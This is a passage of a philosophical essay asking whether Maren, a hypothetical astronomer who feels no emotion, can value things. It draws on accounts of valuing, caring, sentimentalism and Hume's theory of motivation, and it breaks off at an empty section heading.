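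Michael Smith kept the view, which Watson gave up, that valuing something is believing it valuable. For Smith, this means believing that one has good reasons to act in certain ways towards it. He explains such reasons in terms of what a person would want if she were fully rational. An addict may crave his high while believing that he would want to be sober if he had a clear head and reasoned soundly. On this view a person can be mistaken in her values, and someone else can argue her out of them.

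Smith answers the worry about motivation in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), the symposium with Lewis and Johnston in which Lewis's paper first appeared. He argues that if people could judge an option desirable and coherently add "so what?", it would be a mystery how deliberation ever led to action. Adding a separate desire to do whatever is desirable doesn't help, because we would then have to explain how that desire was connected with deliberating. Smith concludes that a person who judges an option desirable either has some motivation to take it or is irrational. Michael Stocker's cases of exhaustion, apathy and despair seem to be evidence against any tight connection between judgment and motivation, since someone in despair may see all the good she could do and lack the will to do any of it. Smith treats these cases as failures of rationality, and he notes that the same conditions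 also stop people from drawing ordinary inferences.

This reply works better for motivation than for valuing. On Smith's view, the person in despair still values everything she believes valuable, and anyone who thinks the depressed Barak no longer values his partnership will reject that view. Unlike the person in despair, Maren has desires that agree with her judgements. Smith's requirement concerns desire rather than feeling, so by his standard she is more rational than most people.

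Kubala reports a further objection from Lewis. The claim that valuing something is believing it valuable is circular unless we can explain the belief without mentioning valuing. Smith avoids the circle by appealing to rational desire, but the success of his account then depends on his view of what reason can require us to want. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) holds that his best-known book gave the wrong answer about what makes intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake) open to reasoned criticism.

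Even if valuing is a kind of belief, it may involve some feeling. In a blog post, *Desiring Valuing and Believing Good* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel holds that valuing gold over molybdenum involves almost the same pattern of behaviour, experience and thought as believing that gold is more valuable. If visiting aliens showed this pattern, he says, we would rightly attribute the belief to them while knowing almost nothing about how they work inside. Maren fits the pattern imperfectly because it includes experience. But Schwitzgebel's general account of belief requires only a close enough match in the respects that matter, and someone who acts on a belief, defends it in argument and revises it when the evidence changes matches the pattern well.

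### Caring and planning

If judgement doesn't set astronomy apart from marine biology for Maren, perhaps her will does. Frankfurt's later account explains caring in terms of the will. According to Frankfurt, to care about something is to want it and to want to go on wanting it, at least until you have reached the goal. You are therefore ready to revive the desire if it begins to fade. You may idly want to flick away a crumb, and be willing to let that desire move you, without caring about the crumb, because you wouldn't mind if the desire disappeared. He says that love, too, consists of desires, intentions and commitments. A review of his book *The Reasons of Love* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes love as less a matter of feeling than of practical concern for the good of the beloved.

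Maren can care about astronomy in this sense. Suppose that after several cloudy months she notices that she is opening her data less often. She offers to teach a course on galaxy formation, because preparing lectures has revived her interest before. Frankfurt writes that when we neglect a desire of this sort "we feel it as a lapse", but "feel" needn't refer to an emotion here. Maren can recognise her neglect as a lapse and correct it, and the rest of his account stays the same if we replace "feel" with "recognise".

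Helm attacks an earlier version of Frankfurt's account, on which caring is a wholehearted decision to endorse a desire. He argues that someone might wholeheartedly endorse a desire to help the victims of a distant famine and still not care about them, while a parent whose child has spurned him may still care despite wishing that he cared less. The parent's case is convincing, and it counts against the claim that caring requires wholeheartedness. The famine case is less convincing once we add what Frankfurt's later account requires. If the donor keeps up her gifts for ten years, gives up holidays to pay for them and reads the latest reports whenever her interest flags, it is no longer obvious that she doesn't care.

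Michael Bratman uses a policy where Frankfurt used a higher-order desire. On the definition Jahn and Beck quote, an agent values something when she desires it and has a policy of treating that desire as providing a justifying end in deciding what to do. A policy is a general intention, such as the intention to wear a seat belt whenever you drive. Policies give Bratman an answer to Watson's question about authority because, unlike stray desires, they hold a person's plans together over the years. They also explain how people can value one of two things they judge equally good. Maren couldn't pursue both sciences, so she settled on astronomy, and she has since treated its needs as reasons when choosing jobs and cities. Forming and keeping such a policy takes memory, foresight and some self-control, but it is hard to find a step that requires emotion.

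Helm's example of Martin can serve as an objection, because Martin seems to have a policy about something he does not value. Martin is a corporate executive who recognizes intellectually that his work is keeping him from his wife and children. Time with them feels like a chore, and he has no great sense of loss. He resolves to take a larger part in their lives and to come to care about their interests. On Helm's view, he won't care about those interests until his attitudes change to match his resolution, which may take a long time.

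Bratman can answer that Martin lacks the desire that the definition also requires, since Martin has to force himself. But suppose Martin acquires that desire and now leaves work early because he wants to be at the school play, although he still wouldn't mind at all if he missed it. Bratman's account implies that he values being there, which many people will doubt. But his calm about the play, like Tomas's about the opera house, is evidence about what he values only because he has feelings about other things, such as his career, and Maren has no feelings at all.

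Policies may also be unnecessary for valuing. Helm mentions the traditional housewife of the 1950s, who may have taken great pride in a well-run home without ever considering whether it was what she wanted. Like Rafael with his football, she seems to value something that she never decided to treat as a source of reasons. Bratman's account is therefore more plausible as a description of one way to value things than as a definition of valuing in general, but that one way would be enough for Maren to value something.

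### Whether Maren's commitments are hollow

Philosophers who give emotion a central place will reply that Maren's commitments are hollow because, although her plans fit together, nothing in them is at stake for her.

Maren's commitments aren't hollow in the way a promise is when the speaker will drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. In another case that Zhang describes, Peta eats an ice cream sandwich at the office because she craves a snack, the vending machine is broken, it is too hot to go out and the freezer contains nothing else. If any of those circumstances changed, she probably wouldn't want it. Maren's aim, by contrast, has survived better offers and an error that lost her a celebrated paper. We ordinarily distinguish a commitment from a whim by steadiness over time, planning and willingness to make sacrifices, rather than by strength of feeling, since whims can be intense.

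Steadiness and sacrifice, however, don't distinguish a commitment from obedience or compulsion. Helm recalls Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many subjects, though obviously distressed, forced themselves to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because the experimenter told them to. They didn't value giving the shocks. Maren differs from them in the ways Frankfurt and Bratman describe: she accepts her aim as her own, counts it as a reason when she deliberates, and would reconsider it if someone gave her a good argument. The experiments still lend some support to the view that valuing requires emotion, since the subjects' distress was the best sign of what they cared about, and Maren could never give such a sign.

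If "hollow" means only that failure wouldn't hurt Maren, the charge is true but merely repeats that she feels nothing. It has more force as a demand to explain why she keeps studying galaxies rather than something else. An ordinary astronomer keeps working because discoveries thrill her. Maren can cite only her judgement that galaxies matter and her policy of acting on it, and she could have adopted the same policy about squid.

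Frankfurt can answer this, because he thinks that love isn't a conclusion from reasons. Parents don't usually love their children because they perceive exceptional value in them; the children seem valuable because their parents love them. Similarly, an astronomer can't justify being thrilled by galaxies rather than by squid. Her thrill explains why she chose astronomy, but an inspiring teacher or a deliberate choice between equal options could explain it too, and a commitment isn't empty just because its origin was arbitrary. Frankfurt does say that we would have no reason to care about anything if our response to the world were "utterly and uniformly flat". Maren's response is flat in feeling but not uniformly flat, because she will cross a continent for one project and make no effort for another.

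### Svavarsdóttir's intermediate account

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir gives emotion a place in valuing without making valuing consist of emotions. On Svavarsdóttir's account, valuing is a first-order conative attitude. It is conative because it belongs with wanting rather than believing, and first-order because it concerns the valued thing itself, not one's desires about it. The attitude grounds stable dispositions to act for the thing, have emotions about it, give it weight in deliberation, and pay attention to it and to whatever seems related to it. Because the attitude is first-order, the account avoids Watson's question about why higher-order desires should have authority. It also explains why a person's feelings, plans and attention tend to focus on the same thing.

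Taken literally, the definition excludes Maren, because nothing in her grounds a disposition to have emotions. But on this definition, as on the layer-account, the dispositions are grounded in the attitude and are not parts of it. Maren might therefore have the same attitude to astronomy as her colleagues and lack only the general capacity for emotion that would let it produce grief or delight. She still has the effects on motivation, deliberation and attention, which are most of those the definition lists. Anyone who denies that she values astronomy would have to explain why the missing effect matters more than the others combined.

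Maren is at a greater disadvantage in finding out what is worth valuing. Svavarsdóttir describes the standard method as getting clear about what something is like and seeing whether one's emotional and motivational response gives one at least a vicarious experience of valuing it for its own sake. This is close to Lewis's imaginative acquaintance, and Maren can carry out only the motivational part.

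How much this matters depends on why people ask whether something has value. Svavarsdóttir contrasts two possible reasons. They might simply want to know, in which case an oracle could save them the trouble of working it out. Or they might ask in order to go through an exercise of thought and emotion, in which case the oracle would be as unwelcome as someone who names the killer on the first page of a thriller. She suggests that defenders of a theory like Lewis's should give the second answer. If that answer is right, Maren can't make up for her disadvantage by relying on what others tell her about value, and her commitment to astronomy will lack one kind of scrutiny that her colleagues can give to theirs.

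## Sentimentalism: how values are said to depend on feelings

Sentimentalists hold that values, or judgements about value, depend on emotional responses. If they are right, Maren's difficulty in finding out what is worth valuing is much more serious. The dependence route to the conclusion that she values nothing starts from a strong version of this view.

Sentimentalists have written mostly about moral value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) introduces their views with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. J., a handyman in a French seaside town, spends a day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knows. The neighbour and his wife eat lunch without offering him any. The work is worth more than 600 euros, but J. asks for nothing. A few days later the neighbour says it would be fun to take a diving course together, which costs about 150 euros.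 J. says he would love to but can't afford it, and the neighbour goes alone.

Most people who hear this feel some indignation and think that the neighbour behaved badly. Sentimentalists give the feeling the primary role, but they disagree about what it does. It might cause the thought, be the thought, help make it true, or be our evidence for it. A philosopher can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

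### From the moral sense to the impartial spectator

Francis Hutcheson, writing in the 1720s, thought that we have more than the usual five senses. Mattey reports in *Notes on Hume's Treatise* that Hutcheson took a sense to be a natural power of receiving ideas independently of the will. If you face a lemon with your eyes open, you see yellow whether you want to or not. For Hutcheson, the moral sense works the same way. If you learn that J. gave up his day for a near-stranger, and you take his motive to be goodwill, a pleasant idea of his action arises in you before you consider whether he might help you too. Hutcheson argued for this sense by elimination. We approve of actions that do nothing for us, so self-interest can't explain our approval, and he didn't think that the goodness of actions was self-evident to reason.

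David Hume agreed that approval is a sentiment, by which he means a feeling and not a lasting disposition such as love. He writes in *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense* that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". In his view, we approve of someone's character in feeling a particular kind of pleasure in it, rather than by noticing the pleasure and inferring that the character is good.

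Hume argues that pleasures differ in kind, so a bottle of wine is not virtuous just because it pleases us. Good wine and good music both please us, but nobody calls the wine harmonious. Moral pleasure comes only from considering a character without reference to our own interest, which is why an enemy's good qualities can win our esteem even though they harm us.

Hume also wanted to explain where this pleasure comes from. He thought it absurd to suppose a separate instinct for each of our countless duties, so he traced the pleasure to a more general principle, sympathy, by which he meant sharing what another person feels. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he compares people to strings wound to the same tension, so that the motion of one passes to the rest. Nobody perceives another person's passion directly. You see J.'s expression as the couple eat, infer that he is hurt,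 and form an idea of his hurt so lively that it turns into the feeling itself. We can also infer a passion from its causes. Hume says that the sight of a surgeon's instruments and heating irons would fill him with pity and terror before the operation began. When a character tends to benefit people, we share their pleasure through sympathy, and this makes us approve of the character.

Sympathy is stronger towards people near us, but our moral opinions don't vary to match. A faithful servant may arouse warmer feelings in his employer than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, yet the employer doesn't conclude that the servant is the better man. Hume answers that we couldn't hold a reasonable conversation if each of us judged people only from our own position. So we adopt a steady and general point of view by sympathising with the people who deal with the person we are judging. Similarly, a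 beautiful face gives less pleasure from twenty paces away, but we don't call it less beautiful, because we know how it would look close up. Hume admits that our feelings don't always follow these corrections, but he says that we at least correct our language when they don't.

Adam Smith, Hume's friend, opens *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* with a similar observation, that even selfish people take an interest in the fortunes of others. His explanation relies more on imagination than Hume's does. You put yourself in J.'s place on the roof, hungry and smelling the food, and find that you would resent the couple. If J. resents them about as much, you notice that his feeling agrees with yours. This agreement is pleasant, and the pleasure is your approval of his resentment as proper. If he had flown into a rage and smashed the skylight, you couldn't have sympathised with him. You judge that the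 neighbour deserves blame when you sympathise with J.'s resentment but not with the neighbour's motives.

Adam Smith corrects for bias with the impartial spectator, an imagined observer who knows the facts and has no stake in them. A passion is proper if every such spectator would share it. We apply the same test to ourselves. Because we want others to sympathise with us, we try to bring our anger or grief down to a level the spectator could share, and this is how Smith explains conscience.

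Maren cannot complete any of these processes. She lacks the moral sense that Hutcheson describes. She can infer from J.'s face that he is hurt, which is where Hume's process starts, but her idea of the hurt never becomes a feeling. She can imagine herself on the roof, but she feels no resentment when she does, so she has nothing to compare with his.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt defends a modern theory related to Hutcheson's. He holds that flashes of feeling cause most moral judgements and that reasoning usually comes afterwards, to defend them. In his best-known example, people condemn harmless incest between siblings but can't say why. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson replies that the evidence for this inability is thin, and that someone who can't state a reason at once may still be responding to one. Joshua May adds that when experimenters provoke an irrelevant emotion, for instance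 with a foul smell, people's moral judgements change only slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that the sentimentalists' main evidence is instead that we condemn the sorts of things that make us angry anyway. It argues that a rationalist has to treat this match as a coincidence. That doesn't seem to follow, since the same injury might prompt both anger and a reasoned judgement. The dispute is also about what causes judgements in people who have feelings, so even if Haidt is right, Maren might reach the same verdicts in another way.

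### Judgements that consist in sentiments

Jesse Prinz thinks moral judgements are emotions, which would rule out the other route. Suppose Ines has a lasting disposition to be angry at ingratitude in others and guilty about her own. The story about J. triggers this disposition, and she gets angry with the neighbour. On Prinz's view, her anger *is* her judgement that he acted wrongly. Maren can produce the sentence "he acted wrongly", but she has no anger to express, so she makes no moral judgement.

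The obvious difficulty is that people seem to make moral judgements calmly. A magistrate hearing her fortieth shoplifting case in a month may feel nothing about it and still think that stealing is wrong. Prinz could weaken his claim and require only that the judge be disposed to have the emotion. The magistrate would then count as making a moral judgement, but Maren would not. However, Prinz would be giving up the simple idea that the judgement is the emotion, and he would need a further reason to think that the disposition matters when it isn't active.

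Allan Gibbard's theory is more favourable to Maren. He holds that to think the neighbour acted wrongly is to think it rational for him to feel guilty and for others to resent him, provided he has no excuse such as ignorance. To think a feeling rational is to accept norms that permit it. Accepting a norm means tending to act or feel in certain ways, and being prepared to avow this tendency in discussion, rather than holding a belief about a fact. In his later work, Gibbard compares such thoughts to plans for situations that may never arise.

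Maren can't resent anyone, but perhaps she can accept a norm that permits resentment. She can argue that J. is entitled to his resentment, tell the neighbour that he ought to feel guilty, and decide how to treat someone who doesn't. She can even plan for having J.'s temperament, though this is an odd plan because she doesn't know from experience what she is planning to feel. But people accept norms for situations they will never face (a childless man can have firm views on what parents should forgive), and Gibbard's account doesn't obviously exclude her.

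Both philosophers are sometimes called expressivists, although the label fits Gibbard better. Expressivists hold that a sentence such as "stealing is wrong" gets its meaning from the attitude it expresses, rather than by describing a fact. The attitude needn't be a feeling. A. J. Ayer appealed to a special ethical feeling in 1936, but his successors found no single feeling common to all moral thoughts, and they now identify moral attitudes by their role in a person's psychology. Philosophers developed expressivism largely to explain why moral judgements motivate people, and plans or higher-order preferences can explain this as well as feelings can.

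On the accounts that treat valuing as a judgement, Maren seemed able to value astronomy because she could judge it important. But Prinz takes moral judgements to be emotions. If all value judgements were emotions, she would have none, and Michael Smith's theory would imply that she does not value astronomy. Frankfurt's theory of caring and Bratman's theory of policies would still allow that she does, because neither requires a value judgement.

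### The fitting-attitude formula

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson gave the name "neo-sentimentalism" to the view that evaluative concepts are concepts of fitting emotion. To think something shameful, on this view, isn't to be ashamed of it. It is to think that shame would be a fitting response. Applied to two concepts, the formula reads:

- X is shameful if and only if shame is a fitting response to X.
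- X is admirable if and only if admiration is a fitting response to X.

Many of its defenders add "and because". They mean that a thing is admirable because admiration fits it, and not the other way round.

The neighbour feels no shame about the lunch, but his conduct is still shameful if shame would fit it, and its meanness is a good reason to think it would. J. may be ashamed that he can't afford the diving course, but that doesn't make his lack of money shameful, because shame about it is out of place. The formula therefore allows people to be wrong about values, unlike the cruder view that the shameful is whatever people are ashamed of. It also fits the way values come in degrees. Maren's withdrawal of her celebrated paper is more admirable than her punctuality and merits stronger admiration, even though she can't admire it herself.

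Whether the formula explains anything depends on what admiration is. If admiring someone were judging her admirable, the formula would mean that a person is admirable when it is fitting to judge her admirable. That is true, but only someone who already has the concept of the admirable could understand it. Christine Tappolet, in *Value and emotions*, avoids this circle by denying that emotions are judgements. She points out that one can be afraid of something without having the concept of the fearsome.

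The word "fitting" introduces a second circularity, because it is evaluative too. David Wiggins and John McDowell accept this one because they aren't trying to reduce value to anything simpler. McDowell calls evaluative properties and the responses they merit "siblings", neither of which comes first. One could try to avoid the circularity by using Adam Smith's spectator, and say that a response is fitting when an impartial and well-informed spectator would endorse it, which looks like a purely psychological fact. But Mark Johnston objected in 1989 that saying people would value a thing under certain conditions describes it without commending it, so someone could accept the description and still ask why she should care.

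If a demon threatened to hurt you unless you admired it, you would have an excellent reason to admire it. Admiration would be appropriate in one sense, but the demon still wouldn't be admirable. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem, and it shows that "fitting" can't mean "supported by any kind of reason".

D'Arms and Jacobson reply that an emotion presents its object as having certain features and fits only if the object has them. Envy, for example, presents a rival as having something desirable that you lack. If a colleague gets the promotion you wanted, envy may fit even though it is unkind and will do you no good. Its unkindness is a reason not to envy her but doesn't bear on whether she is enviable, just as the demon's threat doesn't bear on whether the demon is admirable. Tappolet makes the idea more general, holding that an emotion is appropriate when it correctly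 represents its object as having a certain value.

This handles the demon, but it reduces the formula to little more than the claim that a thing is admirable if and only if it is admirable. Tappolet acknowledges the circularity but thinks the formula is still worth having, because it draws attention to how we find out what is admirable. As Wiggins suggested, we have nothing more basic than admiration to consult when we want to know whether something is admirable.

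Her solution also creates a problem for anyone who hoped to use the formula in the dependence route. If admiration is correct because its object is already admirable, the value comes first and the emotion detects it, so the premise that things have value only through emotional responses is false. To keep that premise, sentimentalists must explain fittingness without presupposing value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as an open problem.

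### Emotions as perceptions of value

Tappolet thinks we find out what is valuable through our emotions, which she considers a kind of perception. A straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, a plane can seem dangerous to a frightened passenger who believes it is safe. Perceptual theorists think that emotional appearances can justify beliefs as sensory ones do. If the neighbour's behaviour strikes you as contemptible, you have some reason to believe that it is, unless you also have reason to distrust your reaction.

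Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, makes the bolder claim that we need affect to see the specific ways in which things are appealing or repellent, and that without it we are "aspect-blind". He is thinking of values much more determinate than beauty or charm, such as the exact way in which one face is charming. He observes that general, formulaic praise sounds hollow because it suggests that the speaker hasn't really noticed the person, while a true admirer picks out particular details. A person who has never seen cherry red can't make many of the judgements about it that others can. Similarly, he thinks, someone who has never been moved by determinate beauty or horror is ignorant of those values. He allows that a cool appraisal is sometimes the right response, but only from someone who has been moved at other times.

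Johnston thinks these values are really there for us to perceive. His opponents, the projectivists, think that we project our feelings onto a neutral world. They might explain disgust by saying that early humans who felt revulsion at waste and rotting carcasses caught fewer infections, so the feeling spread, although nothing was disgusting before anyone felt it. Johnston answers that the evidence fits another explanation equally well, in which carcasses are disgusting whatever we feel and the survivors were those who detected this. He concedes that this doesn't refute projectivism, but it does mean that we can't decide between the two views on evolutionary grounds alone.

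If Johnston is right, Maren is worse off than she would be on some theories that make value depend on feeling, because the values exist and she has lost her only direct access to them. However, his point about praise supports this less than it seems to. Asked to recommend a student, Maren could write that he repeated a whole month of observations because one calibration looked slightly wrong, and that he described the mistake in his thesis when he could have left it out. This specific praise comes from close attention. Most people who attend that closely are also moved, but Maren can do so without being moved.

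Michael Brady has raised a different difficulty for the perceptual theory. If you say that you saw a dog outside, nobody asks why you saw it, but if you say that you are afraid of the dog, it is natural to ask why. And if someone asks why you think a bridge is dangerous, you point to the rotten planks, not to your fear, and Maren can see the planks too. Defenders of the theory reply that the planks, or the lunch that J. didn't get, are ordinary facts, and that something has to take us from such facts to a verdict like "shameful". They think emotion does this, so Maren must do it some other way.

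### Whose responses count

The dependence route also assumes that an entity can value things only if it can have the relevant responses itself. Whether that is true depends on whose responses determine what has value.

On one version of sentimentalism, each person's own responses determine what is right or wrong for them, so an act is wrong for Ines just if she is disposed to disapprove of it. Prinz holds a relativist view of roughly this kind. On this view, nothing is right or wrong for Maren, who feels nothing. She could still learn what is wrong for Ines, but only as a fact about Ines's psychology, like which foods she dislikes. The view is hard to accept for other reasons. If people began to approve of slavery, slavery would become right for them, but it seems more natural to say that they would have become worse people. The view also leaves people very little to be mistaken about, apart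 from what they themselves disapprove of.

To avoid these results, many sentimentalists appeal to the responses of an idealised observer. The observer Roderick Firth described in 1952 knows all the non-moral facts, imagines everything vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth didn't settle whether the observer's reaction has to be an emotion. Nobody meets this description, including Ines. If the worth of her forest depends on how such an observer would respond, her own dread and grief don't give the forest its worth and are at best evidence of it. She and Maren are then both trying to work out how someone else would react.

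A colour-blind decorator who can't tell red paint from green by looking can still get it right every time by checking the code on the tin against a colour chart. On many theories colour depends on how things look to people with normal sight, but nobody concludes that the decorator has no beliefs about colour or doesn't know which paint is red. If value depends on the responses of a community or of an ideal spectator, Maren can use other people's responses the way he uses the chart. She can ask them, read what they have written, and study what they feel ashamed of once they know the facts and have calmed down.

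Adam Smith thought that we make most of our moral judgements by applying general rules, which people first drew from their emotional responses to particular cases. In Shaun Nichols's modern version, we treat a rule as moral rather than merely conventional when it forbids something that upsets us independently of the rule. Nichols allows that a person can then apply the rule on a given occasion without feeling anything. As evidence for his account, he cites psychopathic offenders who seem to draw the moral/conventional distinction poorly, although May attributes their difficulties to faulty reasoning.

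When the rules don't cover a case, Maren has to predict how an impartial spectator would respond to it. Hume's own account suggests that this is possible. We blame a crime in a history book as much as one in our street, and he says this means that we know "from reflection" that the old crime would arouse equally strong feelings if it were as close. So we can know about feelings without having them at the time. Maren even has an advantage here, because she has no favourites and never has to correct for liking her servant better than Brutus.

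She does less well at judging what *merits* a response, because no survey of reactions will settle that. To learn whether envy of a colleague is fitting, she can check who got the promotion, but she also has to know whether the promotion is desirable, which requires going back to her chart or to some principle she accepts. Her knowledge of value will be good where the principles are clear and people's considered responses agree, and poor where they conflict.

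### What an affectless judge doesn't grasp

Maren can be right that a landscape is sublime, but she has never felt awe. Adam Pelser compares someone incapable of awe to a colour-blind person who learns from others that an object is red. Both can have the knowledge without being acquainted with what they know about. Maren also knows that people care about the difference between the sublime and the merely large, but she may not know *why*.

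It is harder to say whether Maren can understand moral truths, because philosophers disagree about what moral understanding involves. For Alison Hills, understanding why an act is wrong means being able to grasp and explain which features make it wrong, and to say what would have to change for it to be right. Maren can do this. She can explain that the neighbour took a day's skilled work from J. and gave nothing back when he had an easy chance to, and that his refusal would have been excusable if he had been penniless. Laura Frances Callahan thinks these abilities aren't enough. In her view, understanding that a practice is wrong because it is racist includes being disposed to be angry or sad about it for that reason, and being willing to abstain or intervene. Maren can't be angry, though she may be willing to intervene.

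Callahan adds feeling and motivation because someone could have all of Hills's abilities and still act on considerations that are not reasons to act. This is a good argument for adding motivation, but it is less clear that it supports adding feeling, if Maren intervenes precisely because the practice is racist.

Hume's view of feelingless minds seems harsher. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, he held that purely rational beings without feeling, if any exist, could not understand the difference between virtue and vice. He also argues that politicians could never have invented morality by training people to praise and blame, because without a natural sentiment of approval, words such as "laudable" and "odious" would mean no more to us than words of an unknown language. But this argument is about a whole population without the sentiment. Maren has grown up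 among people who have it and use the words correctly, so she can learn the words from them, as the decorator learned "red".

### Whether her judgements are borrowed

On a response-dependent theory, Maren's judgements would have no foundation if nobody had ever felt anything. This is not enough to make them borrowed, because the colour-blind decorator's belief that the door is red is still his own, even though it would have no foundation if nobody had ever seen colour.

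A better reason comes from cases of moral deference. Nina asks a specialist whether she may deduct the expenses of her charity work from her taxes, and believes the answer. Aleksi asks a wise friend whether it is wrong to mislead people by leaving out unfavourable details, and believes the answer too. Nina has done nothing odd, but many philosophers feel that something is wrong with Aleksi. Guy Fletcher suggests that this is because moral sentiments are hard to acquire from testimony alone. If so, Maren is permanently in Aleksi's position. Callahan replies that it would be even more alarming if Aleksi became passionate about a moral question just because somebody told him the answer. So Aleksi's problem isn't simply that he lacks a feeling. If the problem is that he can't explain why such omissions are wrong, Maren can overcome it by thinking the matter through.

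Maren can't so easily correct the people she learns from. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to reveal where Jim, a runaway slave, is hiding, but it also appears to him that this would be wrong. Antti Kauppinen takes that appearance to be emotional. Huck got his principles from a slave-owning society, and his feelings gave him some independence from them. Hutcheson thought we correct a faulty moral sense much as we correct mistakes about colour, by finding better conditions and looking again. Maren can't look again, so if everyone around her felt contempt for the children of unmarried parents, her chart would list those children as contemptible.

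She has some ways to check it. She could notice that the same people excuse everyone else for what they couldn't help, and that nobody chooses their parents. She could ask whether an impartial spectator who imagined the children's lives would share these people's contempt. With more education and time, Huck might have reached the right conclusion this way too. But this kind of criticism tests some of a community's responses against others, or against a principle that Maren accepts for other reasons. If the responses all agreed and were all mistaken, she would have only her principles to rely on, and a consistent sentimentalist would ask whether those also came from feelings.

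Ordinary people are often in a similar position. Sophie de Grouchy observed in her 1798 letters on sympathy that we obey general moral sentiments without thinking back to how they were formed. Most people who condemn insider trading have never been moved by a case of it. They rely on a rule and on what others have told them, and nobody takes this to mean that they have no real opinion. They could in principle trace some of these rules back to their own feelings, whereas Maren can't trace any, so she depends on other people more completely than they do. This affects how well she can justify her basic value judgements, but it doesn't show that she has none, or that she can't adopt astronomy as an aim of her own based on them.

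Hume's description of an unfeeling man suggests a different worry, that someone might know which acts are vicious and still be indifferent to them. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume says that someone whom "cold insensibility" leaves unmoved by human happiness or misery must be equally indifferent to virtue and vice, though he doubted that anyone was entirely like this. In *Sources of Morals*, he gives reason the task of showing what our actions tend to bring about, and says that we prefer the useful ones only because we have a feeling for human happiness. Maren can do everything that he assigns to reason. On his account, she could know exactly how the neighbour had wronged J. and still have no preference for treating him any better.

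## The Humean theory of what moves people to act

Hume thought that knowledge alone never moves anyone to act, and that a man without feeling would therefore be indifferent to virtue and vice. The argument from motivation that Maren values nothing relies on a similar idea, with "desire" in place of Hume's "passion". If every action needs a passion and every passion is a feeling, Maren never acts. So it matters whether a passion or a desire has to be felt.

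### Hume's argument in steps

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, attacks the old picture of reason and passion fighting for control of a person. He argues that reason has no power to move us, so it can't be one of the fighters. Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, then uses this result to argue that morality doesn't come from reason. Together the arguments run roughly as follows:

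1. Reason discovers only relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and matters of fact, such as what causes what.
2. Neither kind of discovery moves a person to act unless it serves a passion.
3. So reason alone never moves anyone to act (from 1 and 2).
4. Moral distinctions do move people to act.
5. So moral distinctions don't come from reason alone (from 3 and 4).

Hume supports the second step with the example of a merchant who adds up his accounts with someone. The merchant wants to know the sum because he wants to pay his debt and needs to know how much money that will take. The sum itself doesn't make him do anything. Knowledge of causes works in the same way. If you expect a fruit to be delicious, you want it, and you can work out by reasoning that a ladder would let you reach it. If you cared about neither the fruit nor the ladder, you wouldn't care that the ladder was a way to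 get the fruit.

Hume infers that reason can't resist a passion either, because only an opposing impulse could do that. In this context he writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He adds that a passion doesn't represent anything, so it can't be false or contrary to reason. We can call a passion unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it depends on a false belief or when we choose means that won't work.

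Rationalists reject the first step. They think that reason can also discover what a person ought to do, and that this is neither a fact about causes nor a relation like those in mathematics. Hume challenges them to say what other kind of relation it could be. He gives the example of a sapling that grows from an oak's acorn, becomes taller than the oak and kills it. He thinks the sapling stands in the same relations to the oak as a murderous child does to a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. He dismisses the child's will as a different cause of the same relations. He seems to dismiss it too quickly, because a child can know that the person she is killing is her parent, and knowing is a relation that a tree doesn't have to anything.

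The second step matters most for Maren. Hume's examples concern people who already want something and are working out how to get it, so they leave open whether other conclusions could produce a new want. J., the handyman, might conclude that he owes a neighbour help and want to help for that reason. John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon hold that such judgements can move people without an earlier desire. Hume's claim that passions represent nothing doesn't settle the matter. He says that his anger no more refers to other objects than his being over five feet tall does, but J.'s anger would surely be *about* the lunch. Even if passions represented nothing, a belief might still cause one.

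Hume's evidence for the fourth step is that people often do things because they think them right, and that teaching morality would otherwise be pointless. But the belief that a fruit is ripe also often moves people, and reason can discover that a fruit is ripe. So the argument needs moral opinions to move people without help from any separate passion. Motivational externalists deny that they do. On their view, the neighbour could know he had treated J. badly and not care, and people who do care have a further desire to act rightly. Externalists could quote Hume's remark that "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it" in their support, although he directed it at the rationalists.

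### Calm passions

People often act on a settled concern without feeling stirred. Ines might clear dead brush from the edge of the forest every spring and say that she is just being sensible. Hume argues that reasoning usually causes no noticeable emotion and some passions cause almost as little, so people mistake these passions for reason. He describes these calm passions as "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". They include instincts such as benevolence, resentment, love of life and kindness to children, as well as a general desire for good and aversion to evil.

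A calm passion can be strong. Hume defines strength of mind as the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones, as when someone controls her temper because she cares about a long-term plan. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, cites another passage where Hume denies that passions influence the will in proportion to their violence. We therefore can't measure how much someone wants something by how much she feels.

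It is less clear whether Hume thought a passion could involve no feeling at all. If we know calm passions mainly by their effects, we can attribute one to Ines because she clears the brush, without asking what she felt. That suggests an action needs no noticeable feeling behind it. However, Hume says that calm passions produce *little* emotion, not none. *Of liberty and necessity* classes desire and aversion as impressions that arise immediately "from good or evil, from pain or pleasure", and defines the will as an impression that "we feel and are conscious of". Hume uses "impressions" for lively perceptions such as sensations and emotions, so an impression that its owner could never feel would be a strange exception.

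Hume does not derive every passion from expected pleasure, so someone unable to feel pleasure or pain would not necessarily lack every source of passion. He says resentment can make him want an enemy punished regardless of any pleasure or advantage to himself. His text therefore allows for desires that aim at something other than pleasure and that hardly anyone would notice having. It is not clear that it allows for Maren's desires, because the people he describes also have violent passions, and their calm passions can become violent when circumstances change.

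### Desire as one half of a motivating reason

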